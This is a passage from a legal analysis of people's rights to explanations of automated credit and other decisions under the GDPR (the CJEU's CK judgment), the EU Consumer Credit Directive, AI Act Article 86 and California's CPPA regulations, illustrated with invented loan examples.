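The court then considered the purpose of Article 15 and agreed with Selbst, Powles and the others. It reasoned that people need the information mainly to give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and that they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. Citing Recital 71, the judges found in Article 15 "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The strongest objection was that the safeguards in Article 22 do not include explanation, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had shown. The court avoided it by using the recital to interpret Article 15 instead.

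The judgment did not fully resolve their argument about timing. The court repeated that Article 15 forms a whole with Articles 13 and 14, which use the same words. But a controller that informs people when it collects their data cannot explain a result that does not yet exist. The sensible reading is that the same phrase requires a description of the system beforehand and an explanation of the individual result afterwards, although the judgment does not say this explicitly.

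#### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court's expert had thought that only the formula and the values behind it would let CK understand her profile. The CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that an agency estimates the risk of non-payment from two facts, the number of years an applicant has lived at their address and whether the district has many unpaid bills:

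z = −1.2 − 0.15 × (years at address) + 0.9 × (1 for a high-risk district, 0 for any other)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant has lived for two years in a high-risk district. For her, z is −0.6 and the risk is about 35%, so the phone company, which refuses anyone above 25%, turns her down. The two lines of algebra describe the model completely, but most people could not use them. The agency could instead tell her that she would have got the phone with six years at her address, which would have put her risk at 23%, or with the same two years in another district, which would have put it at 18%.

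Those are counterfactual explanations. The CJEU held that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right to an explanation existed, had proposed almost the same thing in their 2017 paper with Chris Russell.

The passage permits counterfactuals but does not require them, and a company could choose the most harmless variation. In the example, the agency could have truthfully mentioned only the applicant's years at her address and hidden the role of her neighbours' unpaid bills, which she might most want to dispute. The judgment partly guards against this by requiring that the explanation also let people understand which of their personal data the system used. Another problem is that the 25% cut-off belongs to the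 phone company. The agency can say how the score would have changed, but without the cut-off nobody can tell the applicant what change would have been enough.

Under the CJEU's judgment, a model's complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain. The CFPB took the same position on American lenders in its 2022 circular, which has since been withdrawn. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a company that relies on a post-hoc explanation may have to show that it is faithful to the model. Neither the judgment nor the circular specifies how closely an explanation must approximate the model.

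#### Can she check it?

CK complained mainly that the explanation she had received was inaccurate, and there were good grounds to think it was. The Vienna court asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can verify that the decision was based on it.

Under the CJEU's ruling, CK can check whether the underlying personal data are correct, because Article 15 separately entitles her to see them. If Dun & Bradstreet sent the phone operator a different profile from the one it sent her, she can demand that profile too, and the company must explain how it reached the result it actually used. But the court did not hold that CK must receive enough information to reproduce the calculation herself.

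This is a reasonable compromise between disclosing the expert's 25 files and relying on a company's word alone, but it leaves an ordinary applicant in a weak position. CK could tell something was wrong because her "very good" score did not fit the refusal. If the company had sent her a false but plausible explanation, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Trade secrets go to a referee

Austrian law generally excluded the right of access when granting it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because EU law requires the competing interests to be balanced case by case and a country cannot fix the outcome in advance.

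Under the GDPR's recitals, access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the comparison cases the expert had wanted.

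Companies can no longer judge their own claims to secrecy, but those claims can still succeed. Giving the formula to an authority is less risky than sending it to a customer, because authority staff are bound by professional secrecy. An authority can also compare the explanation with the model, which CK could not do.

According to Richard de la Tour, the Vienna court warned that if only the authority sees the detail, the person may be unable to tell whether the company's information is accurate, and so may be unable to contest the decision. She has to trust the authority instead of the company. That is an improvement, but it depends on the authority having the time and technical staff to examine the detail.

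The judgment also leaves unclear when a company must submit its secrets. Read literally, it requires this whenever a company thinks an answer would contain protected information. A large credit agency could then have to send an authority thousands of files a year. In practice the procedure will probably begin only when someone complains, which puts the burden back on the applicant. CK's contract was worth €120 a year, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment.

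### Fines, damages and a new score

In September 2025 the data protection authority in Hamburg, Germany, announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company for breaching these duties. The company, which the authority did not name, used software that had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings. When the customers asked for the reasons, the company did not give them adequate information. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated and improved its procedures.

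The facts of the case matter more than the size of the fine. The authority fined the company for how it answered people who asked why they had been refused. Those people had good credit ratings, so their refusals were as puzzling as CK's. The lender also made its own automated decisions, so nobody had to establish whether it had drawn strongly on another company's score.

OQ's case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA had not adequately explained her score. She had first asked for an explanation before the pandemic. Other German borrowers have sued SCHUFA for damages. Some regional courts awarded modest sums in 2025, while others dismissed claims because the borrower could not show that a lender had relied heavily on the score. The 2023 test is weak on this point because the bank holds the evidence of how it uses a score.

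SCHUFA's new score, which has only twelve criteria, goes further than either judgment required. The CJEU's objection to formulas does not apply to a table of points that an ordinary person can read, and consumers can use subtraction to work out how a change in one criterion would affect their score. SCHUFA had been promising more transparency for some time, so the court was not solely responsible for the change. But after December 2023 the agency had a strong legal reason to prefer a model it could explain, and it simplified the model instead of adding a post-hoc explanation to the old one.

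### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, nine months after the judgment in CK's case, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that companies may make such decisions if one of the three exceptions applies. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the "necessary for a contract" exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

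A serious argument supports the second change. A bank clerk could in principle assess any loan application. If that alternative made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would cover almost nothing, and lenders would have to rely on explicit consent or a special law. Companies also want to know whether the exception applies before they build a system. The Commission maintains that the package as a whole preserves the existing level of protection.

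European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, disagrees. EDRi (2026) argues that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that the looser test of necessity would give companies much more discretion. Courts read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they would have less reason to do so if the same three exceptions became conditions of a permission. Under the looser test, a phone operator that could have had an employee look at CK's file would no longer have to justify leaving the decision to software.

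Neither change would abolish the right to an explanation, which is based on Article 15, or the right to human review. If companies automated more decisions under the contract exception, more people would be entitled to both, but they would lose the chance to insist on a human decision from the start.

Another part of the package could matter more to someone in CK's position. The Commission proposed letting a company charge for an access request, or refuse it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". CK wanted to know why she couldn't have a phone contract, and a company might well have argued that this was such a purpose. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted the rule to depend on abusive intention instead, because the GDPR protects other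 fundamental rights too. The member states' drafts moved in that direction, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, would require the company to demonstrate the abusive intention. Its examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

#### What the member states did

The member states negotiate in the Council of the EU, and their first compromise text, in February 2026, dropped the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. But the change returned in a weaker form in April, according to a Council note to delegations, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The new draft kept the prohibition and its exceptions, but a recital now stated that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it. The May text stated more plainly that a company is not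 prevented from automating a decision just because a human could also take it.

So the Council rejected the Commission's new structure but accepted much of its new test, which it placed in a recital. The right to an explanation was itself in a recital for nearly a decade, and CK's case showed that a court can rely heavily on one.

A Council of the EU note of 1 June 2026 records that many national delegations had also complained repeatedly about the lack of an impact assessment, particularly for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights. The Council had expected to agree on its position at the end of that month. Germany, Austria and six other countries asked for more time, according to the trade association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, and the item came off the agenda.

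The Council agreed on its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position. That may take a while, as the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). In June, Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree on a common text, Article 22 applies as legislators wrote it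 in 2016.

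## A loan application under the EU AI Act and the new consumer credit rules

A lender may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee take part in a decision, but two newer EU laws cover such decisions. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers rights whenever a credit check involves automated processing of their data. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation when a company bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system.

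An invented application shows how the laws apply together. In December 2026 a woman in Vienna applies online for a loan of €8,000. The lender runs her details through a scoring model that it licenses from a software company, and the model puts her risk of default at 12%. The lender normally refuses anyone above 8%. An employee opens the file, reads the score and her bank statements, and signs the refusal.

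### What the employee's signature changes

According to the data protection authorities' guidelines on the GDPR, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority to change the decision and considers the relevant data. If the employee in Vienna met both conditions before signing, the decision was not solely automated, and the applicant probably cannot claim the kind of explanation that the CJEU recognised in CK's case. If the employee signed whatever the model recommended, the applicant can claim it. But she cannot tell which happened, because the lender holds the records.

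Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever the assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, whatever an employee does afterwards. The applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her point of view and ask it to review both the assessment and the refusal.

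The lender must tell her about these rights. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, lenders must inform consumers of their right to human intervention if an assessment uses automated processing. If the lender refuses the loan, it must also tell her that it used such processing and explain how she can contest the result. If it refused her because of a credit database search, it must give her the search result for free, name the database and list the categories of data it considered. American borrowers have had a right to similar disclosures under the FCRA since the 1970s, but neither the FCRA nor ECOA gives them a right to human review.

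The directive does not require a different employee to carry out the review. It allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower will probably repay, so a reviewer cannot approve the loan out of sympathy. The reviewer can, however, correct a mistake. If the model counted a car loan that the applicant had paid off in the summer, a corrected assessment might support a different decision. According to Hogan Lovells, lenders must keep a record of the income, expenses and other circumstances they relied on, so the reviewer should have something to compare with the applicant's account.

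An explanation can also reveal that a lender used data unlawfully. The directive bars lenders from using health data, other sensitive categories of data, or data from social networks in the assessment. If an applicant learns that the model used her social media posts, the lender has breached the directive, even if the posts were accurate.

These rights cover most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages, insurance, tenancies or an ordinary phone tariff like CK's.

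### Which countries are late

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025 and apply from 20 November 2026, according to the text reproduced in LawPlayer's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48*. Austria met the later date with its Consumer Credit Act 2026, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) by Handelsverband, the country's retail association. Belgium's law applies from the same day, according to CMS's *New European rules on consumer credit transposed into Belgian law*.

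Most governments missed the earlier date. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states, all except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia, according to CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. On 1 October the Commission sent a final warning to the 16 that had still not notified it of complete laws. Portugal, one of the 16, had until early December to reply, according to The Portugal Brief's *Brussels Fires Twelve Legal Warnings at Portugal in a Week* (2026). The Commission can then take a country to the CJEU and ask for financial penalties.

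Spain had not passed its reform by 20 November, as Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported the next day. Ireland had not published its legislation when the law firm A&L Goodbody wrote its guide to the directive, around May. Spain and Portugal are habitually late in adopting EU directives. In the Commission's latest scoreboard, which The Portugal Brief quotes, Spain had 27 overdue single-market directives, the most in the EU, and Portugal had 20.

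The delay hurts borrowers because, under the CJEU's case law, a person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If the applicant lived in Madrid, she could ask a Spanish judge to interpret existing Spanish law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive, but she could not use the directive to demand the three rights in Article 18 from her bank.

### Article 86, element by element

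The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds lenders without a national law. *Article 86*, in the Commission's online version of the text at the AI Act Service Desk, sets several conditions that the applicant in Vienna would have to meet.

Article 86 applies only if the deployer took the decision. The lender meets this condition here because it both runs the model and refuses the loan. The condition is harder to apply if the lender buys a finished score from an agency. The Act defines a deployer as an organisation "using an AI system under its authority" (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*). The agency uses the system but does not decide on the loan, while the lender decides but arguably does not use the system. OQ faced the same problem under the GDPR until the CJEU treated her score as a decision. The court could reason the same way here, although the wording of Article 86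 makes that reading harder to support.

Article 86 applies only to decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The annex includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 therefore does not cover an applicant whom a fraud filter rejects. It probably also does not cover an applicant whose lender uses a table of rules that its staff wrote by hand, because the Act's definition of AI excludes such systems. Article 18 of the credit directive has no comparable exclusion.

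Article 86 requires only that the lender decided "on the basis of" the output. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not include the word "solely", so the employee's signature does not defeat the claim. The signature could still weaken the claim, because a recital to the Act describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, and a lender could argue that its employee relied mostly on the bank statements. But a recital cannot narrow an article by itself, and a lender that normally refuses anyone above 8% would have trouble showing that a score of 12% was a minor factor.

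The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR's recitals already give refusing an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. Because the test depends on what the person considers harmful, an applicant does not have to prove that the lender discriminated against her before she can ask why it refused her.

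If she meets these conditions, the lender owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. To explain the system's role, the lender would have to say what the model produced, at what stage, and how the employee used it. The explanation of the main elements covers the lender's whole decision, including the employee's part, whereas the GDPR refers to the logic of the automated processing. Regulation B has a similar rule for American lenders that score an applicant and then pass the file to an employee.

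The Act does not define a main element or state how many there are. It sets no deadline for answering a request, although the GDPR normally gives companies one month. Article 86 also gives no right to contest the decision or have someone review it.

#### When other EU law comes first

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). The European consumer organisation BEUC, which represents more than 40 national groups, interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does (*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

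Article 86 may add very little for the applicant in Vienna. If the employee only rubber-stamped the refusal, the GDPR already entitles her to an explanation. If the employee made a real decision, the credit directive entitles her to an explanation and also to a review, which Article 86 would not give her. The words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 can still fill gaps. For example, the directive's explanation concerns the creditworthiness assessment, so the AI Act could add an account of any other reason the employee had for refusing.

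Article 86 will probably matter more outside lending. Annex III also lists systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. If an underwriter considers a model's output before charging a customer more, the customer may have no right to an explanation under Article 22, and the credit directive does not cover insurance.

The question is harder in countries that are late in transposing the credit directive, such as Spain. EU law "provides for" a right to an explanation in the directive, but a borrower in Madrid cannot yet enforce it against her bank. On a literal reading, she cannot rely on Article 86 of the AI Act either, because the directive already provides for the right. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, since Article 86(3) is meant to prevent duplication.

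### What developers and lenders must disclose earlier

Two other duties in the AI Act apply before anyone asks for an explanation. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Here too, the duty applies even if a person signs the decision. Article 50 sets a separate duty for chatbots, among other systems.

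Article 13 concerns what the software company tells the lender. Developers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe its performance for particular groups and its technical capacity to explain its output. The words "where applicable" leave some doubt about what a developer must disclose if its model has no such capacity. The developer could argue that there is nothing to describe, but it would then have to show how a lender can interpret the output.

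The lender cannot tell the applicant which factors raised her risk to 12% if the software company has given it only the number.

### What the 2026 amendment delayed

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 26(11), to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amendment to the timetable does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

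Article 86 probably cannot help the applicant yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classes the uses in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections. A lender can therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", that the list already exists, and that the legislators would have delayed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

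That reply is reasonable, but another amendment complicates it. The new Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules apply, which includes every credit model in use today. "This Regulation" binds operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, the provision exempts all current credit models from Article 86 until at least December 2027, and afterwards for as long as their design does not change significantly.

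The exemption is broad. According to a recital, once a developer has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market, it can keep supplying units of the same type and model. A software company could launch a scoring model in November 2027 and sell it to new lenders for years. Many lenders retrain their models regularly, but the amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

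The exemption can arguably be read more narrowly. The recital discusses giving developers time and sparing them new certification, which has little to do with a borrower who wants to know why a lender refused her. A court could conclude that Article 111(2) covers only product requirements and does not affect the right to an explanation. The literal reading is still more likely to prevail, because the article refers to the whole regulation.

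| Provision | What the applicant gets | Does a real decision by an employee matter? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation; human review in contract and consent cases | Yes, it usually ends the right | Since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Explanation, a chance to give her view, human review | No | Since 20 November 2026, if her country has passed the law |
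| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice of use | No | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No, if the output still carried enough weight | Formally since 2 August 2026; in practice probably not before 2 December 2027 |

### What a good answer would look like

The lender in Vienna could satisfy Article 18 now, and Article 86 later, with one short letter. An invented version might read:

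> We used a scoring model to assess your application. It estimated a 12% risk that you would default. We normally refuse loans above 8%, but our staff can depart from the model. The employee who read your bank statements found no reason to do so. Two facts raised the estimate most. You started your current job four months ago, and your existing loan instalments take up 38% of your net income. If the instalments took up 25% and nothing else changed, the model would have estimated a risk of 7%. We took these figures from the statements you uploaded. If they are wrong or out of date, please tell us. You can also ask us to review the decision.

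The opening paragraph describes the roles of the system and the employee. The next one gives the main elements of the decision and a counterfactual explanation. Neither law expressly requires a counterfactual, but the applicant can do more with it than with a list of factors. It is also the part most likely to need a post-hoc method. If the lender uses one, it should test the 7% figure by running the altered application through the model. The source of the data matters because the applicant may have paid off a loan since she uploaded her statements.

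A less cooperative lender could write that it had considered "an automated assessment and a review by our staff", and that the main elements of the decision were the applicant's income, commitments and payment history. This would probably fall short of Article 18, because it does not explain the logic of the assessment or its effect. It is less certain that it would breach Article 86, because it mentions the system and some elements of the decision. The only ground for finding a breach would be that the explanation is not "clear and meaningful".

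### Should the right be stronger or simpler?

BEUC wants EU guidelines that would rule out the evasive letter. It argues that the CJEU's reasoning in CK's case also applies to Article 86, because the GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful" and both give people an explanation so that they can exercise other rights. It also cites *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the CJEU held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. The argument is persuasive about the quality of an explanation but less so about its content, because the GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic involved and Article 86 does not mention logic.

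BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Many people never ask, because they do not know a model was involved or assume asking is pointless. A company that believes it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed period. Both proposals are sensible, but guidelines may be the wrong instrument for them. Article 86 gives people a right "to obtain" explanations, which suggests that they have to ask, and guidelines cannot add a duty that the article lacks. BEUC accepts that legislators may have to act if guidelines prove insufficient.

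BEUC's third demand links the explanation to Article 85, which lets anyone complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. For lenders, this is normally the financial regulator. BEUC proposes that consumers request an explanation and then complain if it points to a breach. It hopes that explanations could reveal biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight. However, one borrower's explanation may not be enough to reveal bias, since detecting it usually takes data on many borrowers, which the regulator would have to obtain.

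The European Parliament and Council defend the delay from the developers' position. They point out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. They argue that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs without enough justification. This is a fair argument for delaying Article 13, because a developer might build its documentation one way and then find that the eventual standard requires another. It does little to justify postponing Article 26(11), because a lender does not need a technical standard to tell someone that it uses a scoring model.

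The delay also means that developers do not have to supply the information in Article 13 until more than a year after 20 November 2026, when lenders in Austria had to start explaining the logic of their automated credit checks. In the meantime, a lender has to secure that information in its contract with the developer. A large bank can probably insist on it, but a small shop that offers payment by instalments may have to accept whatever the developer provides.

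Retailers also complain about the credit rules. The Austrian retail association Handelsverband welcomes protection against excessive debt but warns of high bureaucratic costs and less freedom in how people pay. It also objects that the rules arrived just before Christmas. The cost of a full credit check is easier to justify for a loan of €8,000 than for a pair of shoes. This supports lighter checks on small purchases, but it is only a weak argument against explaining a refusal when a shop uses software to assess its customers.

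Some scholars doubt that Article 86 will achieve much even when it fully applies. *The Right to Explanation* raises doubts about its enforceability, and the Act's penalties support them. A deployer that fails to give the notice of use required by Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Article 86 is not among the provisions that carry this fine, so any penalty for breaching it depends on each country's rules. The amended Act requires the Commission to prepare guidelines on Article 26 but not on Article 86, which is a setback for BEUC.

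Since 27 July 2026, consumer groups have been able to enforce the AI Act through collective actions, a change that BEUC had sought since 2022. Few people would sue on their own over the explanation for a refused €8,000 loan, but an organisation could bring one case for thousands of borrowers who received the same evasive letter, if Article 86 applied to the model behind the letters.

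## California: notice, opt-out and access for automated decisions

From 1 January 2027, businesses that use software to make certain important decisions about Californians must tell them in advance, let them opt out or appeal, and explain the result on request. These duties do not apply if an employee who understands the software actually makes the decision. By contrast, borrowers in the EU keep their rights under the credit directive whether a person or software makes the decision.

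The rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which implements the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The act applies mainly to for-profit companies with large revenues or large amounts of personal data. It required the agency to write rules on automated decisions but contained little on the subject. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the provision essentially a placeholder.

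### When software replaces a person

CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to technology that processes personal data and computes results that replace, or "substantially replace", a human decision-maker. A business substantially replaces human decision-making only if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, so the definition excludes software that handles most of a decision and leaves the rest to a person.

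Human involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions:

1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employee who confirms a score without understanding it fails the first condition, so the business still owes all three duties.

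Even a credit score based on simple rules can qualify, as the National Law Review points out, whereas the EU's AI Act probably excludes rules that staff wrote by hand. Calculators, databases and spreadsheets are exempt only if they do not replace human decision-making. As an example of a spreadsheet that would not be exempt, an earlier draft of the regulations described one that a company uses to decide whom to promote.

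### Which decisions count

The duties apply only to a "significant decision", which is one that results in the provision or denial of any of the following:

- financial or lending services, including loans, bank accounts, money transfers and instalment plans
- housing, except where the decision depends only on vacancy and payment
- education, including admission, diplomas and expulsion
- work, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
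- healthcare services

The definition does not cover advertising, and its list does not include insurance or ordinary phone contracts like CK's. It refers to providing or denying a service, so it is unclear whether it covers a low credit limit, the problem in the Apple Card complaint.

The rules cover lending, but exemptions in the CCPA limit how many loans they will reach. The CCPA exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers most household borrowing. It also exempts much of the credit report data that the FCRA regulates. Someone who applies for an ordinary personal loan may therefore have to rely on ECOA and the FCRA. The California rules are more likely to help a sole trader who borrows for a business, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers only personal, family and household finance. The agency deleted references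 to such exemptions from its draft rules because it considered the statute clear enough without them.

### What the business must tell people

A business must give people the notice of use no later than when it collects the data it plans to process. If it already holds the data for another purpose, it must give notice before using the data for the decision. The notice must state the specific purpose, so "to make a significant decision" is not enough. It must also explain how to opt out or appeal, how to request an explanation later, and that the business may not retaliate against anyone who uses these rights.

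The notice must also include a plain-language description of the system, covering which categories of personal information affect the output, what kind of output the software produces, and how the business uses that output. The description must also explain how the business would make the decision for people who opt out. The rules suggest, but do not require, that the business describe the role of any person who takes part without meeting the three conditions. The business can provide the description through a link.

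#### Opting out or appealing

A business must offer at least two ways to opt out. An online business's notice must link to an opt-out form, and a cookie banner is not an acceptable substitute. If someone opts out before the processing starts, the business may not start it. If the request comes later, the business must stop within 15 business days and instruct its contractors to stop too.

The deadline for honoring an opt-out is of little use to someone whose loan application the software rejects in seconds. If the applicant then opts out, the rules do not require the business to reconsider the decision. An appeal would help this applicant more, and the rules allow a business to offer one instead of an opt-out. The person who hears the appeal must understand the software, consider what the applicant submits and have the authority to change the decision.

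Employers and schools have further exceptions for admissions, hiring, work allocation and pay, provided that the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Lenders have only the appeal exception. Many will probably use it, because it lets them automate every decision and pay staff to review only the ones people dispute.

#### Asking how the decision came about

After the decision, a person can ask the business to explain the software's logic. The explanation must let them understand how the software processed their information to produce an output about them. It may include the output and the parameters behind it. The business must also explain how it used the output, for instance whether the output was the only factor in the decision.

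This is an individual explanation, and the standard resembles the one in CK's case. The agency knew of that judgment, which CPPA's *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text* (2025) added to the official file on the rules. But California does not require principal reasons or a counterfactual explanation. A business can choose to add statistics comparing a person's result with other people's. If it has used the software on someone more than four times in a year, it can summarise the results instead of explaining each one.

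When answering an access request, the business can leave out trade secrets and information whose disclosure would weaken its security, its defences against fraud or people's physical safety. The same exception applies to the system description in the notice, but the notice must still state the software's purpose and the person's rights. The business decides for itself what qualifies, and the California agency can only challenge that decision afterwards, whereas in the EU an authority or court rules on such claims.

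A business that refuses part of a request because of an exception to the CCPA must explain why and disclose the rest. But under the rules, an answer does not have to include trade secrets in the first place. A business could therefore argue that omitting them is not a refusal, and not tell the person that anything is missing.

### How the rules became narrower

An earlier CPPA draft also covered software that people used to "substantially facilitate" their own decisions, which would have included a score that a loan officer relied on heavily but could ignore. Hutnik, Burstein and Schneider's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI* lists three activities that would have brought a business under the formal proposal of November 2024: making significant decisions, profiling people for behavioural advertising or as workers or students, and using personal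 data to train certain systems.

The agency removed all of this in May 2025. It also took insurance and essential goods and services off the list of significant decisions. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* repeatedly justifies the cuts as a way to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time", and leaves room to widen the definitions later.

The agency also dropped a proposed requirement for a further notice after an unfavourable decision, which may be the cut that matters most to people whom a business turns down. It wanted to reduce the number of notices and reasoned that people would already have learned of their rights from the notice of use. An applicant who is refused must therefore remember a notice that she may have clicked past when she applied. Under US credit law, by contrast, people receive an adverse action notice after the decision, when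 they have a reason to read it.

Some changes favoured consumers over businesses. The agency deleted an exception that would have let companies refuse an opt-out for security or fraud prevention, although they can still reject a request they reasonably believe is itself fraudulent. Following suggestions from members of the public, it also added the duty to describe what happens to people who opt out.

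#### What each side told the agency

The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), objected to the proposal partly because it conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Governor Gavin Newsom also gave feedback, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations After Over a Year in Drafting* (2025). CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises comments on the narrower version, records businesses' complaints that it still covered routine tools and went beyond what voters intended when they strengthened the CCPA in 2020. One commenter wanted the rules to apply only to fully automated systems. The agency replied that the statute does not limit its powers to "solely" automated decisions.

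Critics on the other side warned that companies could escape the rules by giving a person even "glancing" involvement, and argued that employers had used the same tactic to avoid New York City's law on hiring software. They also cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority. The agency refused to change the text, but answered that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources", and that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of the rules. The critics therefore got some of what they wanted, although a court might give these replies less weight than the regulation itself.

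The agency adopted the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025. CalChamber predicted "significant harm to the state's already-struggling economy".

#### What the rules cost

The agency's cost estimates cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. After the May changes, it lowered its estimate of the direct cost to businesses over ten years from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Some of that reduction came from correcting an assumption about the audits rather than from lighter duties. The automated decision rules account for about $448 million, or 9% of the new total. The agency expects them to apply to 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses it counted, at an average cost of about $8,600 per firm per year.

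That seems affordable for companies large enough to fall under the CCPA, but the agency estimated the number of firms from its "knowledge and expertise", not a survey. The agency also estimated that the package would eliminate 92,000 jobs in its first year and create 358,000 by its tenth. It put the benefits at $282 billion over ten years, all from avoided losses to cybercrime, and attributed them only to the audits and risk assessments. It did not estimate the benefits of the notice, the opt-out or the explanation, so the economic case for these three duties depends on unmeasured benefits.

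### Two lenders and one score

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the reviewer. A florist in Fresno, who runs her shop in her own name, applies for a $20,000 loan to refit it. Two lenders use the same software, which scores her from 0 to 100 based on the shop's sales and bank records and recommends refusing anyone who scores below 60. She scores 54.

At the first lender, loan officers know what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong. They read each applicant's records and overrule the software in about 6% of cases. An officer studies the florist's file, agrees with the score and refuses the loan. This review meets all three conditions, so the lender owes her nothing under the California rules, even if the score was the main reason for the refusal. She can still get the principal reasons under ECOA.

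The lender's record of overruling the software proves that its officers have authority, but not that they reviewed this particular file. During the consultation, businesses asked the agency not to require a review of each individual result, and the agency refused. If an officer confirms 200 refusals in a day without opening the files, the rules probably cover those decisions. They would also cover the lender if it approved high scores automatically and sent only low ones to its officers, because providing a loan is also a significant decision. The lender would then have to give every applicant the notice, since it cannot know in advance who will score well.

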